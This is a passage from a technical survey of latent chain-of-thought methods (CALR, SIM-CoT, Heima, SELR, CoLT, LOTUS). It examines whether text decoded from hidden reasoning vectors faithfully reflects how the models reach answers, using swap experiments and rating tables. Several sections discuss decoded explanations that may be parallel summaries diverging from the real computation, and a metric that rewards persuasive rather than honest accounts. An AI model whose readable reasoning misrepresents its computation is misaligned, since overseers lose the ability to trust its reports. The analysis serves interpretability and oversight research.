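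Wei, Jiang and colleagues attribute both failures to a shortcut that is available during training because the question is visible. CALR ("continuous anchored latent reasoning") hides the question from the network that produces the answer.

They first compress images of written reasoning into 32 vectors and train a reader to recover both the answer and the reasoning from those vectors alone. Then they freeze the reader and train a producer, which sees only the question, to generate 32 thoughts $z$ that the reader and a frozen text decoder can use:

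$$L = -\log p_{\text{reader}}(a \mid z) - \eta \log p_{\text{reader}}(r \mid z) - \lambda \log p_{\text{decoder}}(r \mid z).$$

Here $a$ is the answer and $r$ is the written reasoning. The last two terms are decoding losses. The first is an answer loss without the shortcut, since the question can influence it only through $z$. At first, the producer generates all the thoughts at once. Later, it generates them in four blocks of eight, each building on the previous blocks.

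In the main version, the same vision-language model also writes the final answer and can see the question at test time. To keep the model from ignoring the thoughts, training hides the question every time in the first epoch, half the time in the second, and 30% of the time after that. CALR reached 63.8% on GSM8K, 26 points above Render-of-Thought with the same number of thoughts, but well short of written reasoning. In the version that generates all thoughts at once, accuracy was 39.7% without the frozen reader or the hidden questions, 46.8% with the reader alone, and 52.2% with both.

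The table shows the results of the CALR experiments in percent. The first six rows give accuracy on the 300 test problems. The last two give the share of reference steps that the decoder recovered.

| Condition | Render-of-Thought | Discrete codes | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own thoughts | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Thoughts from another problem | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| One constant sequence | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
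| Random vectors | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| No thoughts | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Own thoughts, question removed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Steps recovered, same problem | 1 | 53 | 74 |
| Steps recovered, different problem | 1 | 13 | 7 |

CALR's answers clearly depend on thoughts made for the problem at hand, but the swap does not show what in those thoughts matters. The model scores 61.9% without the question, so the thoughts must contain the answer or nearly everything needed to get it. The reader's loss also rewards the producer for working out the answer early and storing it in the thoughts. If the producer does this, the decoded steps could still be a summary stored alongside a finished answer.

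A further experiment addresses much of this worry. Its design can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one shop has 5 boxes of 6 pens and sells 8, so the solution is 5×6 = 30 and 30−8 = 22. Another shop has 4 boxes of 9 pens and sells 14, so the solution is 4×9 = 36 and 36−14 = 22. The experiment replaces the block of thoughts that holds the 30 in the first problem with the block that holds the 36 in the second. A model that calculates with the new block should answer 36−8 = 28. Neither problem has 28 as its answer, so the model can't have copied it from either.

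Wei, Jiang and colleagues replaced the second of the four blocks in this way and let the producer generate the last two again. The reader then gave the expected new answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. When they changed the second block only in the reader's input and left the later blocks unchanged, it gave the new answer in 0.8% of cases. The reader therefore seems to take the answer from the later thoughts, which the producer computes from the earlier ones. As a control, they used blocks from problems with the same intermediate result but a different answer, and the reader still answered the original problem correctly in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases.

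This experiment gives much better evidence of step-by-step calculation than any noise test can. But it moves eight whole vectors at a time, so it can't rule out that the vectors hold separate copies of the same information, one used by the decoder and another by the later thoughts.

### What survives for SIM-CoT, and the swap it needs

The strongest evidence about SIM-CoT comes from ProsQA, where it still answers correctly after its thoughts are destroyed, so the text decoded from them is not needed for the answer. On arithmetic, SIM-CoT does need intact thoughts, and on Llama it is much less robust to damage than CODI. This doesn't show that it uses the equations its decoder recovers, because, like Render-of-Thought, it might only need thoughts of a familiar kind.

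There are two reasons to expect better results from SIM-CoT. It keeps its step loss until the end of training, whereas Render-of-Thought drops its image loss before the last stage. SIM-CoT's thoughts also decode to different equations for different problems. But the codes in the discrete system were also specific to each problem, and the model did not use them.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) come closest to a direct test in *SCIT*. They trained their own GPT-2 model in the style of SIM-CoT and ran it on short synthetic problems. In one, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. A second problem leaves 11 red balls, so replacing the 5 in the first problem with 11 should change its answer to 11+8 = 19.

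They exchanged parts of the cache, where a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, per layer for every position it has processed. The key determines how much attention later positions pay to that position, and the value is the content they receive. Replacing the values at the thought positions in just two of the twelve layers made the expected new answer score highest among the candidates in 96% to 99% of cases. Replacing only the keys had much less effect, as did inserting thoughts from problems that shared just the answer or part of the calculation.

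The content of the thoughts can determine the answer in this model, but it is less clear whether it normally does. When Ding and colleagues inserted values from a random problem of the same type, the original answer still scored highest in 60.6% of cases, which they count as only partial evidence that the model needs those values. Their results also vary between models. Newly trained copies of CODI did not reproduce the pattern found in the original, and in several eight-billion-parameter models the exchange worked only at the question's positions, never at the thoughts. They did not check what text a step decoder would produce from the exchanged thoughts.

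The missing experiment is to apply the pen-shop design to the released SIM-CoT models. A researcher would replace the first thought with one that decodes to 4×9 = 36, let the model compute the rest, and check whether it answers 28. As controls, the researcher would swap in constant thoughts and thoughts from problems with the same intermediate result. Running the same swap on CODI would show how much the step loss contributes.

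The position of the swap matters too. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that exchanging internal vectors at the first thought switched the answer to the other problem's in 80.1% of cases, but exchanging them at the fifth did so in only 0.5%. A swap made too late would have no effect even in a model that uses every step. Even if SIM-CoT does answer 28, a further test would still have to edit the decoded number alone.

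## Heima and SELR: thoughts explained in full sentences

Heima and SELR answer questions about images, and each of their thoughts stands for a written passage about the image or the question. A researcher can change a number in an equation and predict the effect on the answer, but a passage like this contains nothing so definite to change. Heima and SELR both learn from LLaVA-CoT-100k, a set of about 100,000 image questions in which three written passages precede each answer: a summary that restates the task, a caption that describes the image, and a reasoning passage that works toward the answer.

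### How Heima compresses a passage

In *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CODI, start from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that takes images as input and is already trained to write the three passages. Their system, Heima, replaces each passage with one thinking token, a new vocabulary entry named after the passage. Training replaces the summary first, then the caption, then the reasoning, and ends with an extra round with all three replaced. The loss is always ordinary word prediction on the thinking tokens, any remaining passages and the answer.

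The summary token is the same for every question, so the token itself contains no information about the image. The hidden vectors that the model computes at that position do vary. The model does not feed the last of these vectors back as its next input, so a Heima thought is not strictly a continuous thought. It is closer to a position in the pause model of Aswal and colleagues, where the input is fixed and the computation happens inside the layers.

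To recover the text, Shen, Wang and colleagues train three decoders, one per passage, each an eight-billion-parameter Llama. A decoder receives a prompt that quotes the question and asks for an explanation of the thinking token. In place of that token's usual vector, it gets $h_k$, the reasoning model's last-layer vector, and it has to write passage $s_k$ without seeing the image. With $q$ for the question and $\eta_k$ for the decoder's weights, the loss is

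$$L_k(\eta_k) = -\log p_{\eta_k}(s_k \mid q, h_k).$$

The reasoning model stays frozen while Heima's decoders are trained, so no gradient from the text reaches the thoughts. Because the decoders are fitted afterward, like the tuned lens, their loss is not an auxiliary decoding loss in the full sense. Any information they recover from $h_k$ comes from the model's own training.

Heima's choice of vector is weaker, because its decoder reads $h_k$, the last layer's output, which affects later positions only through the next token that the output head picks. In a transformer, later positions attend to keys and values that each layer computes from its input, and no layer takes the last layer's output as input. At most of Heima's thought positions, the next token is another thinking token, whatever the image shows. Changing $h_k$ so that the decoder describes a red car instead of a black one would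 therefore leave the answer the same, as long as the output head still picked the same token. Lower layers may hold similar content that the answer does use, but the decoder doesn't read them.

### How much Heima's decoders owe to the question

Shen, Wang and colleagues tested the decoders on 4,300 held-out examples and had GPT-4o rate each text's similarity to the reference passage from 1 to 5. Summaries averaged 4.1, captions 2.7 and reasoning passages 3.2.

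Summaries score highest, but their score is the least informative because a summary restates the question, which the decoder can read in its prompt. Shen, Wang and colleagues attribute the good result to this. Captions are a better test because the decoder can't see the image. They score 2.7, between 2 (only a tangential connection) and 3 (shared key elements but significant errors or omissions).

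In the paper's main example, the question is which brand a car belongs to and which badges show it. The caption decoder describes a sleek black sports car with a logo like a cross with a circle, and the reasoning decoder identifies the badge as BMW's. The question mentions the car and the badges but not the color or the brand, so those details probably came from the thoughts. Shen, Wang and colleagues say that the reasoning decoder deduces the brand from the symbol. But that decoder receives only the question and the reasoning thought, never the caption, so its text does not build on the caption. More likely, the model had already recognized a BMW and the reasoning thought reflected this.

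To measure how much the thoughts contribute overall, one could train the same decoder with the question and a constant vector in place of the thought, then see how much the real thoughts improve on its score. A reader may do just as well without the vectors, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found on factual questions. Shen, Wang and colleagues give no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 3.2 for reasoning passages comes from the question and the decoder's general knowledge.

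They also did not remove or swap the thoughts to see whether the answers changed. Heima's average accuracy on six image benchmarks was 58.0%, compared with 61.1% for the model that writes out the passages. On most of them, it generated about 13 tokens instead of 150 or more. Much of the loss was on mathematical questions. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.6% on MathVista, a math benchmark, but rose from 70.7% to 72.8% on MMBench, a general one.

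Giving each passage more thinking tokens did not help. The average was 58.0% with one token per passage, 56.5% with two and 57.1% with 32. This weakly suggests that the answers did not rely on the details of the passages, since more tokens could hold more detail, but longer sequences of thinking tokens may also be harder to learn.

### One model that reasons and explains

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues present SELR ("self-explainable latent reasoning"), which trains a single model to produce thoughts and translate them, without separate decoders. Their image model is a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. As in Coconut, it feeds each final hidden vector back as the next input, so later positions receive the same vector that the model will translate. It then answers with the image, the question and the thoughts in its context.

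The same model generates the explanation in a second run. The input is a decoding prompt followed by the thoughts, without the image or the question. The decoding prompt is a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning encoded in the vectors that follow it. Since both runs use the same weights, the prompt makes the model translate the thoughts instead of answering.

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $I$ the image, $d$ the decoding prompt and $a$ the answer. The answer loss is

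$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a \mid I, q, z_{1:K}),$$

where $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Zhao and colleagues combine it with one of two decoding losses:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{|s|}\log p_\theta(s_{1:K} \mid d, z_{1:K}), \qquad L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{|s_i|}\log p_\theta(s_i \mid d, z_i).$$

The full-chain loss requires decoding the entire reasoning chain from all the thoughts together, so the model can distribute the content among them freely. The single-step loss picks one step $i$ at random and requires decoding it from the matching thought alone. The step can be chosen uniformly, or each step can be twice as likely as the one before, which makes the probabilities 1/7 for the summary, 2/7 for the caption and 4/7 for the reasoning.

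Because the same weights produce and translate the thoughts, the gradient of either decoding loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{text}}}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial \theta}\right|_{z\ \text{fixed}} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{d\theta}.$$

The first part makes the model better at translating its existing thoughts, and the second makes the thoughts themselves easier to translate. SIM-CoT also has both effects, but in two separate networks, while Heima has only the first effect.

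| | SIM-CoT | Heima | SELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A separate decoder | Three separate decoders | The reasoning model |
| Text loss changes the thoughts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decoder sees the question | No | Yes | No |
| Decoded vector becomes a later input | Yes | No | Yes |

The single-stage version of SELR trains on the sum of the answer loss and the full-chain loss. A multi-stage version starts with the single-step loss, then switches to the full-chain loss with six thoughts for arithmetic. For images, it keeps the single-step loss and three thoughts throughout. The image passages are long, and the model decodes them somewhat better one at a time. GPT-4o rated the complete text 3.44 to 3.46 with the single-step loss and 3.25 with the full-chain loss.

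### Accuracy with and without the decoding loss

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Heima on Qwen. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks and the average number of tokens per response.

| Training of the 3B model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.86 | 49.9 |
| Written passages | 61.25 | 218.8 |
| Heima | 60.94 | 22.8 |
| SELR, answer loss only | 61.50 | 15.6 |
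| SELR, single-stage | 63.72 | 15.7 |
| SELR, multi-stage, uniform | 63.47 | 13.3 |
| SELR, multi-stage, doubling | 63.31 | 13.5 |

Adding the decoding loss raises SELR's score by about two points in the most direct comparison, from 61.50% to 63.72%. SELR also leads Heima by more than two points. Heima started from the model trained on written passages, while SELR started from the original model. But SELR reached 62.5% to 63.0% when Zhao and colleagues started it from a fine-tuned model that scored only 56.1%, so the starting point doesn't explain the lead. SELR's advantage over the original model is small, and it shrinks to 0.11 points with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen.

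The original model's score makes it harder to show that the thoughts matter. The model averages 62.86% without writing a summary, a caption or a reasoning passage, and learning to write them lowers its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues blame the rigid format, and they may be right. But the model can evidently answer most of these questions without the three passages, so it has little need to use compressed versions of them.

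Arithmetic depends more on intermediate steps. On GSM8K with the one-billion-parameter Llama, multi-stage SELR scored 42.46%, compared with 30.83% for a retrained Coconut and 64.06% for written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues leave out CODI because it offers no way to explain its thoughts. Both CODI and SIM-CoT score considerably higher than SELR on this model.

Removing the full-chain decoding loss from single-stage SELR lowered its GSM8K score by only 1.1 points, while removing the single-step loss from the first stage of the multi-stage version lowered that version's score by 4.5. Assigning each thought its own equation therefore seems to contribute more to the gain than making the whole set of thoughts translatable. On SVAMP, however, the multi-stage version scored three points higher without the single-step loss.

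### Decoding quality against Heima

SELR's texts are closer to the reference passages than Heima's, especially the captions. The table shows GPT-4o's similarity ratings from 1 to 5.

| Passage | Heima | SELR, uniform | SELR, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4.1 | 4.30 | 4.24 |
| Caption | 2.7 | 3.27 | 3.26 |
| Reasoning | 3.2 | 3.38 | 3.42 |

The Heima figures are identical to those Shen, Wang and colleagues published for their 11-billion-parameter model, so the comparison involves different reasoning models and different test examples. SELR does better with a much smaller model, which makes the result more impressive but harder to attribute to any one design choice. On reasoning passages SELR's lead is slight, and Heima scores higher on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap (32.7 against 32.1 and 31.6).

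The summaries are the most revealing comparison because Heima's decoder reads the question in its prompt, while SELR has to reconstruct the question's content from a vector. SELR still does slightly better, so its thoughts carry a good deal of information about the problem. SELR's better captions also make sense, because its loss pushes image details into the thoughts, which Heima's loss can't do.

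### The argument from shared weights

Zhao and colleagues argue that SELR's explanations are also more faithful. Heima uses one network to reason and another to explain, so the explanation can diverge from the computation. SELR uses the same parameters for both, which they believe inherently aligns the explanation with the computation.

Part of this is plausible, because a model that feeds its own vectors back has to learn to interpret them and can use some of that skill to translate them. A separate decoder has to learn the vector space from scratch, or at least adapt to it. SIM-CoT's results are consistent with this, since a decoder built from the same model worked better than larger ones.

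SELR's two runs can still perform different computations even though they share weights. A language model can translate French and add numbers with the same weights because its input determines which ability it uses. SELR's two runs have very different inputs, since one contains the image and the question and the other contains a decoding prompt. The model could therefore learn to use one part of a thought when decoding and a different part when answering, or to ignore the thought when answering and use only the image.

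Comparing SELR with Heima can't isolate the effect of shared weights either, because SELR also differs in other ways. Gradients from its text loss reach the thoughts, its translator has no access to the question, and the decoded vectors feed into later steps. To isolate the effect, one would train a second version of SELR with the same losses but a separate copy of the weights for the translator, then test both versions by intervening on the thoughts.

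### Scoring the text against the answer

To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agrees with the model's final answer on held-out examples from LLaVA-CoT-100k.

| SELR version | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 0.448 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| Multi-stage, uniform | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
| Multi-stage, doubling | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.240 |

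They take the gap between correct and wrong answers as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning rather than a generic explanation made up afterward. The gap is evidence against generic text, which would fit correct and wrong answers about equally well, but not against a parallel summary, because the way SELR learns to decode would produce a gap anyway.

The decoding loss trains the model to reproduce the reference reasoning, which leads to the reference answer. A well-decoded text will therefore agree with the model's answer when that answer is correct and disagree when it is wrong. Suppose a question has three options and, regardless of what the model answers, the text supports the right option half the time and each wrong option a quarter of the time. The text then agrees with 50% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. These rates almost exactly match the reported pattern, even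 though the text in this hypothetical example doesn't depend on the model's answer.

A model that mistakes a BMW for an Audi may repeat the mistake in both the caption and the answer, so a parallel summary can be consistent with a wrong answer.

The score can also be low when the text is accurate. In one GSM8K problem, Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the task is to find how long the return takes. SELR's decoded text is 4−1 = 3, 3×10 = 30 and 30/6 = 5, but its answer is 2. Zhao and colleagues present this as an unfaithful explanation, and it may be one. But the model may also have carried out these steps in its thoughts and then failed to use the 5 when it wrote the answer. In that case the text would describe the thoughts accurately, and the mismatch would show where the model went wrong.

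The same goes for careless reasoning. If a model ignored the numbers in a table of countries and answered "the UK" out of habit, an honest account would contain no support for the UK and would get a lower score than a text that invented a suitable figure. The metric favors a persuasive case for the answer, which is what an overseer would least want from an unfaithful explanation.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on MathVista, where single-stage SELR scored 0.210 and Heima 0.167. They describe this as a relative improvement of 25.5%, but both scores are low. SELR answered 65.1% of MathVista questions correctly, yet its text agreed with its answers less than it had with the wrong answers on LLaVA-CoT-100k. On unfamiliar mathematical questions, the decoded text gives little idea of why the model answers as it does.

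Zhao and colleagues define "self-explainable" more carefully in their discussion of limitations. They say it means that the model can decode its thoughts and that the text gives some signal of faithfulness, not that the reasoning is fully transparent. They also argue that tests altering written reasoning have no direct counterpart for continuous thoughts. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers can swap thoughts between questions in much the same way.

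### When the image stays in view

Other image models give some reason to expect that such swaps would change little. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test of four systems that reason about images in vectors. For every model and dataset, at least one way of replacing the thoughts with uninformative vectors changed accuracy by no more than two points. The result was similar on questions that need more explicit steps. The likely reason is again the shortcut. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points out that in image models the shortcut uses the image as well as the question.

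*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) finds that the thoughts of three image models become more alike as the models generate more of them. SELR seems to avoid this, since its three thoughts decode into different passages that fit the problem. But a model can still fail to use distinct thoughts, as happened with the discrete codes in the CALR experiments.

A swap test on SELR could use two photographs and one question, such as what brand a car is. A researcher would give the model a picture of a BMW, replace the resulting caption thought with one from a picture of a Ferrari, and have the model recompute the reasoning thought. If the model answers "Ferrari", the inserted thought has overridden the image. If it answers "BMW" but the new reasoning thought decodes to an argument for Ferrari, the decoded text contradicts the answer.

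## CoLT and LOTUS: changing what is decoded and which part of the model decodes it

Like SELR, CoLT ("chain of latent thoughts") answers questions about images after producing three thoughts. Its decoder has to turn each thought into the next reasoning step, whereas in SIM-CoT and SELR the decoder produces the step that the thought stands for. LOTUS, a system for arithmetic, changes the decoder instead by having the output head that writes the answer also decode the steps from the thoughts. Either change might tie the readable text more closely to the answer, but the evaluations of both systems mainly measured accuracy, speed and readability.

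### How CoLT trains its thoughts

Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, start from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and divide each written solution in the training data into three consecutive pieces, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The model produces three thoughts, feeding each one back as its next input, and then answers with the image and question still visible. In forward decoding, a separate decoder with 0.6 billion parameters receives one thought, $h_k$, and has to write the next piece of the solution:

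$$L_{\text{fwd}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_t \log p_\phi\big(r_{k+1,t} \mid h_k,\, r_{k+1,<t}\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of thoughts and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. This is SIM-CoT's step loss with the target moved ahead by one step, and its gradient reaches the thoughts in the same way. The sum begins with $h_0$, which Hu and colleagues don't define, and stops before $h_K$, so the last thought, the one closest to the answer, has no target text.

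Backward decoding goes from text to thought. The decoder reads an earlier piece of the solution, $r_{k-1}$, and its final hidden vector, $\tilde h_k$, should point in the same direction as the thought:

$$L_{\text{bwd}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \frac{\tilde h_k}{\lVert \tilde h_k\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(h_k)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h_k)\rVert}\right\rVert^2 .$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the thought as a constant here, which is meant to keep thoughts from collapsing onto trivial decoder outputs. A third loss, called internal supervision, trains a small network to predict each thought from the one before it. Each of the three losses has a weight of 0.2.

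The stop-gradient is hard to reconcile with the results. If the backward loss treats the thought as a constant, it can change only the decoder, which the model doesn't use when it answers. Adding it to the answer loss alone should therefore not change the reasoning model. Yet it gives the largest improvement of any single loss. The table shows accuracy averaged over four image benchmarks.

| Losses added to the answer loss | Accuracy (%) |
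|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| Forward | 68.0 |
| Backward | 69.3 |
| Internal | 65.8 |
| Forward and internal | 70.2 |
| Backward and internal | 71.3 |
| Forward and backward | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.8 |

When the forward loss is also active, the backward loss can affect the thoughts indirectly by changing the decoder that the forward gradient passes through. It can't do this when used alone, so the 5.7-point gain must come from something the formula leaves out. The training code may let the backward loss's gradient reach the thoughts. In that case, the loss pulls each thought toward a vector that a small model computed from earlier text without seeing the image, and a thought that matched this vector perfectly could carry no new information.

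### CoLT's results

CoLT averages 79.1% on eight benchmarks. The same Qwen model averages 75.7% with written reasoning and 69.5% when it answers directly, and SIM-CoT built on that model averages 74.0%. CoLT is about ten times faster than written reasoning. On one benchmark, it generates a response in 0.32 seconds instead of 7.24, because three vectors replace about 142 tokens.

The thoughts may not account for all of CoLT's gain. Its largest leads over written reasoning are on ChartQA, which asks about charts (74.7% against 65.1%), and TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs (81.3% against 75.2%). On both, written reasoning beats direct answers by only about one point. Intermediate steps seem to matter little on these benchmarks, so much of CoLT's gain probably comes from better weights.

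Accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% with the smallest decoder to 75.4% with an eight-billion-parameter one, whereas larger decoders hurt SIM-CoT. But the decoders that hurt SIM-CoT were larger than its reasoning model, and none of the decoders tested here was larger than the reasoning model it was used with.

When Hu and colleagues took a model trained with three thoughts and ran it with only one, it lost 5.2 to 5.5 points on three benchmarks but still beat direct answering by 4.8 to 6.3 points. The later thoughts therefore help, but possibly not through their content, since Render-of-Thought also got worse with fewer thoughts even though its accuracy did not depend on which problem they came from. Hu and colleagues also tested robustness by blurring images and misspelling questions, but these tests do not show whether the answer uses the thoughts. As evidence of readability, they give two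 decoded examples, one of which describes the green slices in a puzzle's pattern row by row.

### Does predicting the next step help?

Forward decoding makes intuitive sense because a model that is about to add 180 and 60 needs both numbers, whereas it may never use a description of a step it has finished. In the problem about 600 employees, with one thought per equation, SIM-CoT requires the third thought to decode to "180+60 = 240". Forward decoding requires this of the second thought, which makes the content available earlier and gives later thoughts more chance to build on it.

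However, the decoder learns to predict the next step of the reference solution, which may not be the next thing the model computes. If we treat the second thought as the encoding of the third equation, the forward loss is the same as SIM-CoT's loss, except that each equation must be encoded one thought earlier. The model can store "180+60" for the decoder and still compute its third thought, or its answer, directly from the question, in which case the decoded text would be a parallel summary written in advance.

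A thought's main influence may not be on the next step either. In tests by Li and colleagues, an early Coconut thought often influenced the last one directly. To check whether a prediction guides the model, one would edit the second thought until it decodes to "180+70 = 250", recompute the third, and see whether it now decodes to "600−250 = 350".

The accuracy results don't show that the shift helps. On the four benchmarks in the table, CoLT averages 68.0% with only the forward loss, while SIM-CoT, which decodes the current step, averages 70.6%. The comparison is rough because the two also differ in other ways, such as decoder size.

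### LOTUS: a block of vectors for each step

A SIM-CoT thought must encode a whole equation in one vector. LOTUS, introduced in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, gives each step a block of vectors, one per token. The Llama versions have six blocks of 25 vectors between the question and the answer.

The model computes all 150 vectors together. It starts from learned placeholder vectors $E$, runs them through all its layers, adds the result to $E$, and repeats. With $f_\theta$ for the model, which can see the question throughout,

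$$h^{(0)} = f_\theta(E), \qquad h^{(t)} = f_\theta\big(E + h^{(t-1)}\big), \quad t = 1, \dots, R.$$

This is a looped transformer, which gains depth by reusing the same layers. The main version uses $R = 6$. After the last loop, the output head reads every vector separately, and the step loss compares its prediction with the corresponding token of the reference solution. If $T_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of step $i$ and $N$ is the number of reference tokens,

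$$L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p_{\text{head}}\big(T_{i,j} \mid h^{(R)}_{i,j}\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{ans}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{step}}.$$

The model writes only the answer, using the question and the finished vectors as context, and never turns the steps into text.

This design fixes one weakness of SIM-CoT, whose decoder can finish a half-written equation by itself. LOTUS's output head receives one vector and no earlier symbols, so if it outputs 180 at the right position, the result was already in that vector.

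The drawback is that separate predictions may not fit together. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem start with the promotions and half with the bonuses. The head could then give 30 and 10 equal probability at one position and 180 and 60 equal probability at another, so reading the positions one by one might produce "600×30/100 = 60". The step loss doesn't penalize such mixtures, so LOTUS relies on the loops, which compute all the vectors jointly, and on the answer loss, which favors combinations that lead to the right answer.

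**LOTUS-aux** keeps the loops but replaces the output head with a decoder modeled on SIM-CoT's. The decoder starts as a full copy of the language model. After loop *n*, it reads block *n* and writes step *n*. Like SIM-CoT's decoder, it is trained with teacher forcing and is not used to produce the answer.

### Accuracy and speed

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The LOTUS figures are averages of three runs. SIM-CoT here is the version built on CODI. The scores for SIM-CoT and written reasoning are those Wei and colleagues published.

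| Model | Direct answer | SIM-CoT | LOTUS-aux | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

On the largest model, LOTUS performs nearly as well as written reasoning, while SIM-CoT remains further behind. LOTUS averages 63.9% on three other arithmetic benchmarks, slightly above the 62.1% for written reasoning. The output head and the separate decoder do equally well at this size. On GPT-2, the decoder version is much worse and varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

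Both the loops and the step loss improve accuracy. The three-billion-parameter model with loops but no step loss reached 63.3%, a point above SIM-CoT, and the step loss added 6.7 points. Having enough loops is essential, since a model trained with two loops instead of six solved only 14.6% of the problems.

LOTUS takes 133 milliseconds to produce its thoughts, compared with 339 for written reasoning and 88 for CODI. Its advantage over written reasoning grows when the steps are full sentences, because LOTUS still needs only six loops. With full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and reached 68.1% accuracy, while written reasoning took 964 milliseconds and reached 68.4%. SIM-CoT did poorly on sentences when Yerram and colleagues tested it on a smaller model. LOTUS may avoid this problem by giving every word its own vector, so that the wording and the numbers don't have to share one.

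### What the blocks contain

On the GSM8K test set, LOTUS's output head ranked the reference token first at 70.9% of positions and in the top five at 85.8%. LOTUS-aux's decoder got 84.3% of tokens right when it was given the correct earlier symbols (teacher forcing), but only 64.5% when it continued from its own output. Teacher-forced scores can therefore overstate how well a decoder works on its own, though some of the drop may come from misalignment, since one extra symbol shifts everything after it.

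Matching the reference is also too strict a test. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The reference solution starts with 16−3−4 = 9. LOTUS's first three blocks decode to 3+4 = 7, 16−7 = 9 and 9×2 = 18, which is equally valid. The remaining blocks contain fragments and repetitions of the answer.

The LOTUS paper looks for such alternatives systematically, using 341 training questions for which another model had found a second correct solution that was absent from the training data. It searches the vectors for intermediate numbers that occur only in the second solution. These numbers ranked in the top five at some position 64.0% of the time. Some hits are expected by chance across 150 positions, but the head also gave these numbers much higher probability than random numbers from other questions. This is more informative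 than finding the reference steps, because the step loss never trained the model to produce these numbers on these questions. The result doesn't show which of the two solutions, if either, the answer comes from.

The examples of wrong answers show that the decoded text and the model's answer can differ widely. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute when, 40% of the way through, a restart takes 20 minutes and she has to begin the download again. The correct answer is 160 minutes, but LOTUS-aux's decoder writes a calculation that ends in 140, and the model answers 120. In another problem, the decoder keeps repeating 10+2 = 12 while the model answers 36. With LOTUS itself, the numbers of the correct solution to that problem appear in the last block, but the model answers 30 instead of 18. The paper therefore calls these readings diagnostic and says a correct answer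 doesn't require a clean chain.

### One output head for the steps and the answer

Using the output head makes it harder for the text and the answer to rely on separate parts of a vector. In LOTUS, the head applies the same matrix $W$ to the steps and the answer, and the model uses the vectors that the head decodes into steps as context when it answers. This links the text to the answer more closely than in SELR, which translates its thoughts in a separate run.

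$W$ also has many more rows than columns. In the one-billion-parameter Llama, it has about 128,000 rows, one for each token, while a vector $h$ has 2,048 numbers. Practically any change to $h$ changes the score of some token, so a second copy of a result in $h$ can't leave the head's scores completely unchanged, though it can leave a separate decoder's output unchanged.

It can be nearly invisible, though. Suppose only three tokens mattered, "7", "cat" and "self", and one vector gives them scores of 12, 3 and 1 while another gives 12, 1 and 3. Both make "7" almost certain, with the same loss of about 0.00014. But the layers that compute the answer take in the whole vector, so the difference between the two could encode another number. The model can also still use the shortcut from the question to the answer.

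Removing the answer loss gives a hint that the readable content and the answer are connected. A model trained on the step loss alone ranked the reference token first at only 9.1% of positions, compared with 70.9% for full LOTUS. If the two losses shaped separate copies of the reasoning, removing the answer loss shouldn't make the step loss's copy unreadable. But the step loss directly rewards these predictions, so the low score may only mean that this training run went badly.

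A test with narrower blocks, however, suggests that for many problems the model doesn't need the step-by-step layout that makes its reasoning readable. When the trained three-billion-parameter model ran with one vector per block instead of 25, leaving six in total, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 51.4%. Six vectors can decode to at most six tokens, too few for two short equations, yet the model still did far better than one trained to answer directly. The six vectors may still hold the key numbers in a form the head doesn't decode.

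Some of the 18.6-point drop must come from unfamiliar conditions, because running the same model with one loop cut accuracy to 22.7%, well below direct answering. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the missing text mattered.

To swap content in LOTUS, a researcher would have to hold the replacement vector in place through all the remaining loops while the other blocks adjust to it. If they replaced the vector that decodes to 180 only once, after the third loop, the model could recompute 180 from the question in the fourth.

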